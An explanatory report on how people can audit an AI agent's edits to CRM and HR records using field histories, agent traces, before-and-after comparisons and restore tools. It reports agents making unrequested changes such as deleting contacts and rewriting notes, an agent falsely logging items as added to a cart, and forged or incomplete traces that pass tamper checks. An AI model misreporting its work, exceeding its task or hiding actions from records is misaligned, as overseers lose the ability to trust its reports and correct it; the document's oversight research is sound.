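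### Who writes each account

Ruth can have up to three accounts of the same work. The model writes the report, the agent's software writes the trace, and the CRM writes the history. Because the agent doesn't write the history, it can't make its work look better there than it was.

A trace is independent of the model, but not of the software that runs the model. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a design in which that software carries out each tool call and signs a receipt with a key the model doesn't have. The model then can't invent a search, but a fault in the software could still produce a false receipt. *Notarized Agents* (2026) points out that when the agent platform signs the receipts, whoever operates the agent holds the key, and proposes that the service receiving the action sign instead. A field history also comes from the receiving service, but it is usually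 unsigned.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) sets a stricter test for independence. It includes the team that runs the agent in the party under audit, and requires that neither the team nor the agent be able to alter or forge the record. A history therefore fails the test if the agent's account can delete entries or otherwise administer it. The agent might delete evidence of its own edits without any bad motive, for example when asked to clear out old data.

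The same test applies to people. If one administrator runs both the agent and the CRM, Ruth may still rely on the history because she mainly worries about the agent's mistakes, but an outside auditor would want to know what else that administrator could change.

Even a fully independent history contains values the agent supplied. If Deal Assistant writes "customer agreed to February by phone" in a deal's next-step field, the history is good evidence that this sentence entered the record at 10:42, but it is not evidence that anyone made a phone call.

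### Occurrence and completeness

Auditors check records for occurrence and completeness, two tests that Zhao takes from ISA 315, an international auditing standard. Occurrence means that the recorded events really happened, so an invoice for a sale that never took place fails this test. Completeness means that the records include every event that happened, so a real sale that is missing from the books fails this test.

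An entry in a field history is very good evidence that the field changed. There are a few exceptions, such as when Salesforce logs a postal code that an automation rule replaced before saving. Histories are less reliable as a complete record, because changes are missing when fields are untracked, records are deleted or entries expire.

Zhao classifies a claim about an agent as contradicted, supported or undecidable. In a constructed example, a company states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. If the approval log is complete, one external email with no logged approval contradicts the claim. To support the claim, the company has to show that its records include every external email and that a person approved each one.

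Zhao proves that support is impossible if a violation could happen without changing the independent records. The proof compares two possible histories of the same period. Applied to Ruth's deals, it goes like this:

1. In one case, Deal Assistant makes the 65 requested changes and nothing else. In the other, it also rewrites a description, which the CRM doesn't track.
2. The field histories are identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only the histories must give the same verdict in both.
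3. If the verdict on "the agent changed nothing else" is "supported", it is wrong in the second case. If the verdict is "contradicted", it is wrong in the first.
4. The only verdict that is never wrong is "undecidable".

Adding the agent's own trace doesn't get around the proof, because the proof assumes that the agent's side may leave actions out of its records. Ruth can reach a verdict if she trusts the trace, but then she is relying on the agent's software rather than the history.

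The two kinds of claim in an agent's report therefore need different evidence:

| Claim | What contradicts it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| "I postponed the 25 deals on your list" | One listed deal with no entry for its close date | An entry with the right new date on each of the 25 deals |
| "I changed nothing else" | One other entry that the agent caused | Evidence that the history covers every field and record the agent could change |

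When Ruth checks the claim about the 25 deals, her list makes up for much of the risk that the history is incomplete. As long as the CRM tracks close dates, she knows which entries to expect and can see if one is missing. She has no such list for changes she didn't ask for.

A log can have integrity, meaning that nobody has altered its entries, and still be incomplete. In Zhao's example, the agent's log has a valid signature and lists three emails, but the company's mail gateway shows four. The signature proves only that the three entries are authentic. The fourth email may not be the agent's, because a person could have sent it from the same account. A field history can also leave it unclear who made a change when an agent edits under its user's name.

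The example is invented, and Zhao didn't test the method on a real company. The proofs also assume that the independent system accurately records whatever passes through it. This is reasonable for most CRM entries, but the auto-reply case shows that an accurate entry can still mislead its reader.

### What an agent trace adds

A field history contains only changes that succeeded. In the allergy task, it would have no entry whether the agent's attempt to correct the allergy was refused or the agent never tried. The clinic needs to know which happened, because a refusal may mean the agent's permissions need to change, while an agent that never tried has a different fault. Sadon and colleagues could tell the difference because their gateway logged the full content of every call, including blocked ones.

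A trace can also show what the agent read. If Deal Assistant deleted a contact as a duplicate, the trace may show whether it opened both contacts first or saw only two matching surnames in a search result. Reading can itself be a problem, such as when an agent opens 300 patient charts to answer a question about one patient. Field histories don't record what an agent read, although some audit logs record views.

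| Question | Field history | Agent trace |
|---|---|---|
| What did the field hold before? | Yes, if the system tracks the field and keeps its values | Only if the agent read it |
| Did the agent try something that failed? | No | Usually |
| Which records did the agent read? | No | Usually |
| Did the edit set off an automation rule? | Often, though the entry may not name the rule | Rarely |
| Could the agent's software leave out a change? | No, unless it can administer the history | Yes |

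Traces can also have gaps. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 frameworks for building agents and found that in every one, only the agent's own software wrote the trace. The paper also tested SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, exactly as released. When the model sent several tool calls at once, the software refused them and recorded neither the calls nor the refusal. This or a similar omission affected 19 of 28 runs. The resulting traces looked complete, but they left out failed attempts, which are one of the main things people read a trace to find.

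Gaps like this were uncommon. Among 365 unaltered traces, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent. But a reader can't tell from a trace whether it is misleading. When the researchers altered traces on purpose, 20 human readers, voting in groups of three, noticed 37% of the alterations. The best AI reader noticed about half. A tamper-evident seal didn't expose false traces either. In 28 runs, the researchers made an agent's software write a false trace and seal it, and the seal passed verification every time.

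A second record outside the agent's software worked far better. Dai and colleagues logged the messages between the software and the model, the programs the agent ran, and the files it changed. They compared this log with the trace in both directions and found 64 of 66 alterations. The check for added or changed text raised no false alarms on 84 clean traces.

In the experiment most relevant to field histories, the agent's software changed the output of a failed test to a pass before the model saw it, so the log of messages contained the same falsehood as the trace. The log of programs had recorded the failure, and it revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. A field history is similar to the log of programs because it records what happened in the system where the agent's action took effect.

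These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not carry over to CRM work. A field history also contains much less information than the record in the experiment. It covers a single product, omits failed attempts, and can't confirm what the agent read. It can show whether an update in the trace reached the record, but only for the fields it covers. An entry with no matching step in the trace is also worth checking, though an automation rule or a colleague may have made the change.

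### What EU law will require of logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must make it possible to identify situations in which a system may present a risk, and to monitor the system after it goes on sale and while it is in use. The article lists minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for certain biometric identification systems.

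The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. As the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets out, there are now two dates:

| Kind of high-risk system | Article 12 applies from |
|---|---|
| Systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

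A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Companies that use a high-risk system must retain the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

An agent that reassigns sales deals is unlikely to count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The National Law Review lists employment among the uses in Annex III, so an agent that helps decide who gets a promotion could well count. An agent that only enters a raise the HR manager has already approved probably wouldn't, even though both HR agents edit the same employee files.

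Zhao objects that Article 12 requires recording without naming the records that would settle a particular claim or who should write them. The article also doesn't mention old values or a second, independent record, so a company could apparently comply with logs that come entirely from the agent's own software. To find out what an employee's salary was before the agent changed it, the company would still need the audit reports from its HR system.

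## Checking a whole task from record histories

When Deal Assistant reports that it has finished with the 40 deals, Ruth Adler needs to check whether it made the changes she asked for and whether it changed anything else. She can use her request to work out where to look for the changes she wanted, but not where to look for any others.

### Checks that miss unrequested changes

Programmers have the same difficulty when they write software to check agents. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and each benchmark needs a program that decides whether the agent completed a task. Abrich (2026) tested two of these programs in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* by adding mistakes by hand to correct runs.

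In the WorkArena benchmark, agents fill in forms in ServiceNow. Abrich filled in one more field than the task asked for and submitted the form. WorkArena passed all 36 of these runs when it checked the result only once, after submission. A script in the web page sets a flag when someone changes a field outside the task, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. WorkArena can also check after every step. It then caught the extra field if Abrich filled it in first or if it was a drop-down menu, but it still passed all eight runs in which he filled in another type of field last.

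One task in AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, asks the agent to request money from each coworker who hasn't paid for a work dinner. The correct run sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last one, so one coworker received two. The tests still passed the run because they checked only that each coworker had been sent a request. They also passed a run that added the same song to a queue twice. In total, duplicates passed in six tasks. A counting rule such as "exactly one new request per coworker" rejected the duplicates and still accepted the correct runs.

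Both programs were much better at detecting missing or wrong work. They rejected 252 of the 261 runs in which Abrich left something out or entered a wrong value. In the other nine, the form's default value happened to be correct, so the omission did no harm.

These results don't show how often agents make unrequested changes, or how often such checks miss them, because Abrich wrote the mistakes after reading the programs' code and 48 of the 84 planned WorkArena comparisons produced no usable result. But agents do make duplicate calls on their own. Among 249 older AppWorld runs that created a payment request, Abrich found 29 that made the same call twice, and in six of those the database ended up with two identical requests. The benchmark marked all 29 runs as failures.

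A person with a checklist can make the same mistake as these programs. If Ruth checks 25 deals and finds a later close date on each, she has confirmed those changes but hasn't checked for others. Asking a second AI to look for them may not help much. Abrich cites a test in which the best AI judge at recognising bad side effects did so in only 24.1% of the 232 runs that had them.

### Comparing everything before and after

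A more thorough check compares all the data and asks for an explanation of every difference. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, built a benchmark on this principle, using replicas of Slack, Box, Google Calendar and the ticketing product Linear. It works in five steps:

1. Software copies the database before the agent starts.
2. The agent carries out the task.
3. Software copies the database again and lists every record that is new, missing or different.
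4. It compares the list with the changes that the task calls for, including how many there should be.
5. It ignores fields that change by themselves, such as the time of the last update. If any other difference is left over, the agent fails the task.

Let D be the differences between the two copies, E the expected changes and I the differences to ignore. The agent made every requested change if D contains all of E. It changed nothing else if D contains nothing outside E and I. A check that only tests whether D contains E, like the AppWorld tests that passed the duplicates, can't detect these other changes.

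Suppose Ruth had asked the agent to postpone the 25 deals by exactly ten weeks. The comparison would then sort the differences like this:

| Difference between the copies | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New owner on a deal | 40 | Expected |
| Close date ten weeks later on a listed deal | 25 | Expected |
| New last-modified time on a deal | 40 | Ignored |
| Different description on a deal | 3 | Left over |
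| Missing contact | 2 | Left over |

Ruth would have five changes to read instead of 70. In a benchmark, an agent fails if even one change is left over, but Ruth could review each leftover change, since some may be harmless. If her company had the automation rule that moves each deal's review date, another 25 differences would appear until someone added the rule's effects to the expected changes.

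Nine models, most of them from 2025, passed between 29% and 76% of Agent-Diff's 224 tasks when they had no documentation for the products. A failure can mean missing work or an unrequested change, so these figures don't show how common unrequested changes were.

The method relies on an isolated copy that nobody else is using. In a live CRM, copies taken at nine o'clock and noon would also differ by everything the rest of the sales team had changed in between. The company could use the field histories to remove other people's changes to tracked fields. The remaining list would contain the agent's changes and other people's edits to untracked fields, but it would still be shorter than the full list of differences.

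This combination would be particularly useful to a company that tracks only owners and close dates, because its histories miss all five unrequested changes. A backup from the night before would contain the three old descriptions and both contacts, so comparing it with the current data would reveal all five changes.

The comparison covers only stored records, though. Pysklo and colleagues leave notifications out of their replicas because the agent can't see them. If reassigning a deal automatically emails the customer, Ruth would have to look for that email elsewhere.

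### Forty pages, and two that no longer exist

Without such a comparison, Ruth has to open the record page for each of the 40 deals, find the history entries from 1 December and compare them with her request. At a minute per deal, that takes 40 minutes, which is tedious but possible. For 400 deals, it would take most of a working day, so she would save little or no time by having the agent make the changes.

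The main problem, however patient Ruth is, is that she can only open the records she thinks of. The two deleted contacts have no pages to open. If the agent also postponed another salesperson's deal, the entry is on a page she has no reason to visit. And if the agent postponed the wrong deal, she may see only that a deal on her list still has its old close date. That deal's history can't show which one the agent postponed instead.

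A list of all deals sorted by last-modified time would help a little. It would bring the other salesperson's deal to her attention, unless someone had saved that deal again since. She would need similar lists for contacts, accounts and other record types, and none of the lists would include deleted records.

Spreadsheets have long had this problem. *TellTable Spreadsheet Audit* (2008) describes a system that kept a detailed record of changes to shared spreadsheets and let users filter it. The underlying program, OpenOffice Calc, recorded changes cell by cell, so filling a whole column at once produced many separate entries. The developers noted that they might need a display that reconstructed such block operations. Ruth has a similar problem because she wants to see the transfer of 40 deals as a single change, but her CRM records it in 40 separate histories.

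### Grouping entries by task

The entries themselves usually contain enough information to bring some of them back together:

| Way of grouping | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Filter by editor and time | An agent with its own login, and a known start and end | The agent signs as the user, or several programs share a login |
| History report | Someone who sets it up, and permission to read it | Changes to fields or kinds of record that the report leaves out |
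| Shared task identifier | Agent software that sends it and a record system that stores it | Any change that arrives without it, such as one by an automation rule |

#### Filtering by editor and time

In Salesforce, if the company tracks changes to owners and close dates, a query for all changes that Deal Assistant's login made to deals on 1 December would return 105 rows, two for each of the 40 new owners and one for each of the 25 changed close dates. The query searches all deals, so it would also find a changed deal that Ruth hadn't thought to open. Contacts and accounts need separate queries.

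If the agent logs in as Ruth, the same query returns its edits mixed with hers. She could probably pick out most of the agent's edits by their timing, because nobody reassigns 40 deals by hand in two minutes. This would be harder if the agent worked slowly through the afternoon while she edited other deals. A separate login for the agent solves this unless two people give the same agent tasks at the same time.

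Filtering by editor can also remove the entry that explains a mistake. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, tested agents in software where the data changed while they worked. In one set of tasks, the agent had to book a clinic appointment, and the location of a session changed after the agent had seen it. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 attempts without any notice of the change, and in 15 of 16 when the confirmation step showed the current location.

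Someone reading only the agent's own entries would see a booking that matched everything the agent had read. To understand the error, they would also need the entry showing that somebody else had changed the location a moment earlier. A checker should therefore use the filter to find the affected records, then read everyone's recent entries on those records and on any others the agent relied on.

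#### History reports

People who don't write queries can use a report instead. SAP's report on one user's changes is a good example. HubSpot's property exports are less suitable because Ruth has to choose the properties in advance.

#### A shared task identifier

The most direct solution would be for the agent's software to attach a task code to every change, and for the record system to store that code with every entry. Ruth could then search for all the changes from task 0412, whichever records they affected and whoever's login the agent used. Zendesk's sequence IDs and Jira's grouped saves do something similar, but they link only the results of one action or save, and a task can involve hundreds.

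A company could imitate this in an ordinary CRM by adding a "last agent task" field to its records and tracking that field's history. The agent's software, not the model, would write the task's code into the field with each save, and an entry for the new code would appear beside the other changes, with the same time. But a second save to the same deal during the same task wouldn't change the code, so no new entry for the code would appear. Deleting a contact doesn't write a code anywhere, so the software would have to keep its own list of deletions.

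HubSpot already groups changes this way for its automatic workflows. *Restore workflow CRM property changes* describes how an administrator selects a workflow and a period of up to 14 days, then sees the records it created, the records it deleted and the properties it modified on separate tabs. If agent tasks had a similar view, Ruth would see the two contacts under "Deleted records" without having to suspect anything. HubSpot can do this because it stores each workflow's name with the changes, but a CRM usually stores no such name for a one-off request to an agent.

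### HubSpot's restore tool

Users can still find and reverse many of an agent's changes at once with HubSpot's other tools. They can search a record's history by source, and each row has an option labelled "Restore all from this source". HubSpot refers users to its restore tool for this option.

According to HubSpot's *Restore CRM changes*, the administrator chooses a source, such as manual changes, an import, a connected app or a workflow, then the kinds of record to include and a time within the last 14 days. The software shows a preview listing each change with its source, the record's name, and the current and last known values. Before restoring anything, the administrator selects the records and types in the number of changes, a sensible precaution against reversing thousands by accident.

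The preview lists changes across many records, so it is useful even if nobody restores anything. If Deal Assistant connects to HubSpot as an outside app, choosing that app as the source should bring up the 68 changed values on Ruth's deals, including the three descriptions. She wouldn't have to export each property separately or open 40 pages.

The tool has awkward limits for this purpose. It requires Super Admin permissions, which a sales manager may not have. Administrators can filter by user only for manual changes, so if Ruth and a colleague use the same connected app on the same morning, she can't separate their agents' edits by name. The tool also handles one type of change at a time, so reversing both new records and modified values takes two restores.

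Ruth also can't rely on the ordinary Undo button. It appears briefly after a person edits a value, but it doesn't cover changes made through the API, connected apps or workflows, according to HubSpot's *Undo property value changes*.

#### What restoring a value leaves behind

Restoring a field's old value doesn't reverse what happened because of the new one. Suppose the new owner of a deal sees the February close date and tells the customer there is no hurry. Restoring the December date in the CRM doesn't undo that conversation or any email that an automation rule sent after the agent's edit.

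Restoring can also erase later corrections. The tool overwrites the current value with an earlier one, according to HubSpot's *Undo bulk edit*, which announced an earlier version of the tool. If the new owner has since corrected one of the agent's close dates, restoring all 25 would remove that correction. The preview shows the current value, so an administrator could leave that deal out, but only by noticing that its date differs from the one the agent entered.

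The announcement adds that restored records generally don't re-enter workflows or lists. If an agent's edit removed a customer from a series of reminder emails, restoring the old value might not put the customer back in the series.

The restore tool doesn't bring back deleted records, so an administrator would have to recover the two contacts from the recycling bin or import them from a file.

HubSpot's restore tool documents its changes better than many agents do. HubSpot records each restore in its audit log and keeps the original edit history. It also offers, in beta, a spreadsheet of everything a restore attempted, showing who ran it, the values before and after, and why anything failed. With a file like that for every agent task, Ruth could answer most of her questions.

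### How well people check an agent's changes

No published study appears to have tested how well people check an agent's edits in CRM or HR records. The closest evidence comes from studies of spreadsheets, software code and web tasks, in which people judged work an agent had done or was about to do.

#### One rule instead of 500 cells

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built PISTA, an Excel agent that pauses after each step to show what it did, why, and the formula it used. The user can correct that step before the agent continues. The researchers first tried a simpler version with eight people. It highlighted every cell a step had changed, which participants found overwhelming.

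In the main study, 16 people, mostly graduate students, each did one financial task with PISTA and one with an ordinary agent that made all its changes and then summarised them. When participants explained what the agent had done, they gave an average of 4.38 relevant points with PISTA and 2.94 with the ordinary agent. They completed about the same share of the work, 53% with PISTA and 50% without it. They detected 2.12 problems per session with PISTA and 1.75 with the ordinary agent, including problems that the software pointed out. Because that difference and the study were both small, there is better evidence that PISTA helps people understand the work than that it helps them catch mistakes.

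Sabouri and colleagues argue that software should show the rule behind a group of edits. If one formula changes 500 cells, the user should see the formula and the cells it applies to, because people think about whether the formula is right. The same idea would work well for Ruth, because her 65 requested changes reduce to two rules. One gives 40 deals a new owner, and the other moves 25 close dates back by ten weeks. The three descriptions and two contacts don't fit either rule, so they would stand out.

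The software should derive these rules from the history entries, not from the agent's summary, which may leave out the exceptions. It should also compare the affected records with the request. "25 deals postponed by ten weeks" looks correct even if the agent missed one deal on Ruth's list and postponed another that wasn't on it. "24 deals on the list and one other" would show her what to check.

Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people should take part while the agent works instead of reviewing the result afterwards. Approving each of 42 saved records would defeat Ruth's purpose in using an agent. PISTA groups small operations into larger steps, though, so a similar agent might stop only four times, once each for the owners, close dates, descriptions and contacts. When it stopped for the descriptions, Ruth could have told it to leave the salesperson's notes alone. But one participant said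 that trusting PISTA more meant not needing to be as thorough, so frequent pauses don't guarantee careful checking.

#### Noticing that something is gone

*Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of a tool that maps a program's parts and marks what changed after an AI agent edited the code. Twelve developers used it on their own projects for a week. One had asked an agent to make an Android app "more robust". The developer was surprised to see "-1" in the map's legend, and it turned out that the agent had removed a sound that warned users of problems.

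Another developer had asked for a program to be split into several new parts. The map showed none, so the developer suspected a problem before running the code. In both cases, the developer looked more closely because a count didn't match the request. A CRM could prompt Ruth to check in the same way with a line such as "2 contacts deleted".

Ten of the 12 developers said Rasoi made them more confident in their own understanding of the code, while only two said it increased their trust in the agent. That seems a good outcome for a checking tool. But the study didn't compare Rasoi with the lists of changed lines that programmers already use, so it can't show which works better. Another weakness is that the coding agent itself writes the program description that Rasoi turns into a map. A CRM summary could avoid this by using entries that the agent didn't write.

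#### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

A clearer display can make people faster and more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) report three 12-person studies of an agent that uses websites. In the first, one participant had the agent order a pizza and two side dishes. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart contained only two. Agents' false reports are a good reason to check the system where the change was supposed to happen. In this case, a glance at the cart would have been enough to catch the error.

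The researchers then tried several ways of summarising the agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the two displays. The difference is still plausible, since participants often accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable, and a flowchart draws attention to the process.

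In their last study, the researchers combined these ideas in a new display. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A neat summary of Ruth's 70 changes could have the same effect, particularly if it put the 65 correct ones first.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how people approve an agent's actions before it carries them out. Each of 80 volunteers made 12 decisions. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer connects it with the earlier copying.

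| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved |
|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% |
| Those details, the user's instructions and all earlier steps in time order | 32.5% |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Linking the steps seemed to help further, but that additional difference could be due to chance. A field history resembles the chronological list without the user's instructions. Adding the original request to the history would probably be an easy way to help people check an agent's edits.

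Shortening the list can be risky, depending on how the software chooses what to leave out. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs of web agents and found that only about a quarter of the logged steps mattered for checking the agent's answer. Their tool picks out the pages the answer relied on, and in a study with 14 people it reduced the time they needed to check an answer correctly.

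Keeping only the steps relevant to a request works well for a question such as which apartment is cheapest. But for Ruth's request, it would discard the five changes she most needs to see. Field histories also need less trimming, because they record only changes and not an agent's searching and scrolling.

#### Reading histories

Some evidence suggests that a record of what happened helps people and AI models find a fault. Dai and colleagues found that three AI examiners named the fault in 74% to 91% of runs when given the records of coding agents' work, but in 17% or less when given only the finished code. Five people who read one record per task named the fault, by majority vote, in 11 of 14 tasks. Ruth should similarly learn more from a field history than from the current state of her deals, though this experiment used records of coding work, not field histories.

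*WikiSTAR* (2026), the study closest to reading a record's history, describes a tool that puts all the edits to a Wikipedia article in a table, with the text before and after each one. Readers can filter the edits by section, date or words, and an AI model labels them by type. Three people tried the tool, including a journalist who used it to trace the debates in the article on vaccines. The journalist read the tool's summaries, then opened the edits behind them, which is sensible because an AI may have got the summaries wrong.

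Three users are too few to establish how well it works, and they were studying how an article had developed, not looking for an agent's mistakes. They also chose which article to read, whereas Ruth doesn't know which records to open.

### When one record is enough

Many people who open a history don't care about the task behind a change. An employee who takes a call from a customer wants to know why that customer's case is closed, and Dr. Patel wants to know whether Ellen Novak smokes. Neither needs a list of the other 39 cases or charts that an agent edited the same morning.

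For someone checking a single record, a history organised by record is better because it shows the agent's edit in order with people's changes to that record before and after, as long as the system tracked them. It also suits someone checking months later, when the person who gave the agent its task may have left the company and a restore preview in HubSpot will have expired, but the record usually still exists.

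Privacy is another reason to keep the single-record view. If an agent gives 40 employees a raise, Maria Lopez should be able to see what it changed in her file, but not her colleagues' salaries. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that different readers need different views of an agent's work, all linked to the same action identifier. They say someone affected by an action may need to see only that action, the authority behind it, the organisation responsible and a way to have it corrected.

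A field history records an agent's edits and sometimes helps reverse them, but it doesn't provide a way to challenge them. Public descriptions of agent systems often lack one too. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 papers and other documents and found that 37 clearly described how a system records its actions, but only two clearly described how to recover from a wrong action, and only one clearly described how to challenge it. Their sample favoured documents with a lot of technical detail, and companies may have procedures they don't publish.

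The single-record view helps only someone who has a reason to open the record, and it shows mistakes one record at a time. Suppose the new owner of a deal opens it in April because a customer has asked about a promised discount. If the company tracks changes to descriptions, the history shows that Deal Assistant rewrote the notes on 1 December at 10:42. The new owner can explain the problem to that customer, but two other deals also have rewritten notes, and their customers haven't called yet. An administrator could use the editor and time from that entry to search for the agent's other changes that morning and find both deals.
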